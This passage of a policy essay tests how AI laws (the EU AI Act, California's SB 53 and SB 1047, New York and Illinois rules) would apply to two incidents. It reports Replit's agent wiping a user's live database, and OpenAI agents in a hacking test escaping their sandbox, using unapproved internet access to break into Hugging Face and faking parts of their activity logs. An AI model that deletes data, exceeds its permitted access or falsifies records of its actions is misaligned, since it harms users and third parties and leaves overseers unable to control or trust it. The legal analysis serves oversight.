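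Dario Amodei took the argument further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate on that pace too. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second step would limit capability, but only how fast it grows. A slower pace would give engineers and regulators time to improve the limits on scope. OpenAI used its two pauses in much the same way.

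The proposal depends on competitors keeping an agreement that each could gain from breaking. Anthropic evidently takes that temptation seriously, since its own policy already accounts for what competitors do. In September, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, the Illinois representative Daniel Didech and Wiener called on AI companies to form a similar agreement, an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did so even though all three of their states already had safety laws.

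### The Replit deletion under these laws

When Replit's agent wiped Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025, none of the main rules had begun to apply. The EU's rules on general-purpose models were weeks from taking effect, and New York, Illinois and California had not yet finished their laws.

The result would have been much the same if all of these laws had been in force. Building a business application isn't one of the EU's high-risk purposes, so neither Replit nor Lemkin would have had high-risk duties. If Lemkin had been building a tool to rank job applicants, the duties would have applied to that tool, but not obviously to the agent writing its code. The state laws would have applied only to the developer of a large enough underlying model, and the temporary loss of about 2,400 records is far from a catastrophic risk.

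A law written around Newsom's criteria might have done better, because he mentioned sensitive data as well as high-risk settings. If the law counted the executives' records as sensitive, it could have required Replit to keep test and live databases apart. Replit separated them within days anyway, but a rule would also have covered its competitors. The gap here was the lack of any rule about access, rather than the difference between regulating uses and regulating capable models.

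### The Hugging Face break-in under these laws

The break-in of July 2026 involved no customer and no high-risk use, so the EU's first track did not apply. The second track covers this kind of company, but probably not the internal research model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so it is less clear whether the exclusion covers its part in the attack. Either way, the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until about three weeks after the attack.

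SB 53 had applied to OpenAI since January. It required the company to have a framework that addressed internal use and models getting around oversight. Whether OpenAI also had to report the attack depends on whether it was a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four categories. Three require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

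Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each condition of that category and concluded that the law arguably required no report. They thought deception was possible but hard to prove, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had hidden what they did. The exception for evaluations probably didn't help OpenAI, because its test was designed to bring out hacking skill, not deception. KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, interprets the exception as covering the test, but the statute's wording is narrower. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

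California reached the same conclusion. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". But the outside researchers published their report after the hearing, later that month, and according to Mission Local the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue than it was in July, though the catastrophic-risk condition is still an obstacle. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation.

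A duty to report the attack would have changed little. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and it announced this the next day, well within even the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. An earlier report could have helped if it had covered the message board and the unapproved internet access, which a team at OpenAI noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack. No current state law clearly requires a company to report a near miss like that. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report unexpected abilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. They would also let regulators demand details, because current laws require reports to contain little more than a date and a short description.

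Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is plausibly right about reporting, since the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. It is more doubtful that a kill switch would have stopped the agents, because OpenAI could already shut them down but didn't know it needed to.

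OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wants California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company asked for mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and for stricter security throughout development. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI at the time of its incidents. It would apply to models based on their capability, as estimated by compute, but much of what it required would limit what a model can reach.

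Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, warned that such costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but added that the safeguards may still be needed. OpenAI made the point about costs a year earlier, while arguing for fewer state rules. The objection would be strong if the new duties applied to everyone. Keeping the $500 million revenue threshold would weaken it, but would also let a small company with a very capable model run the same dangerous test with no duty to monitor it.
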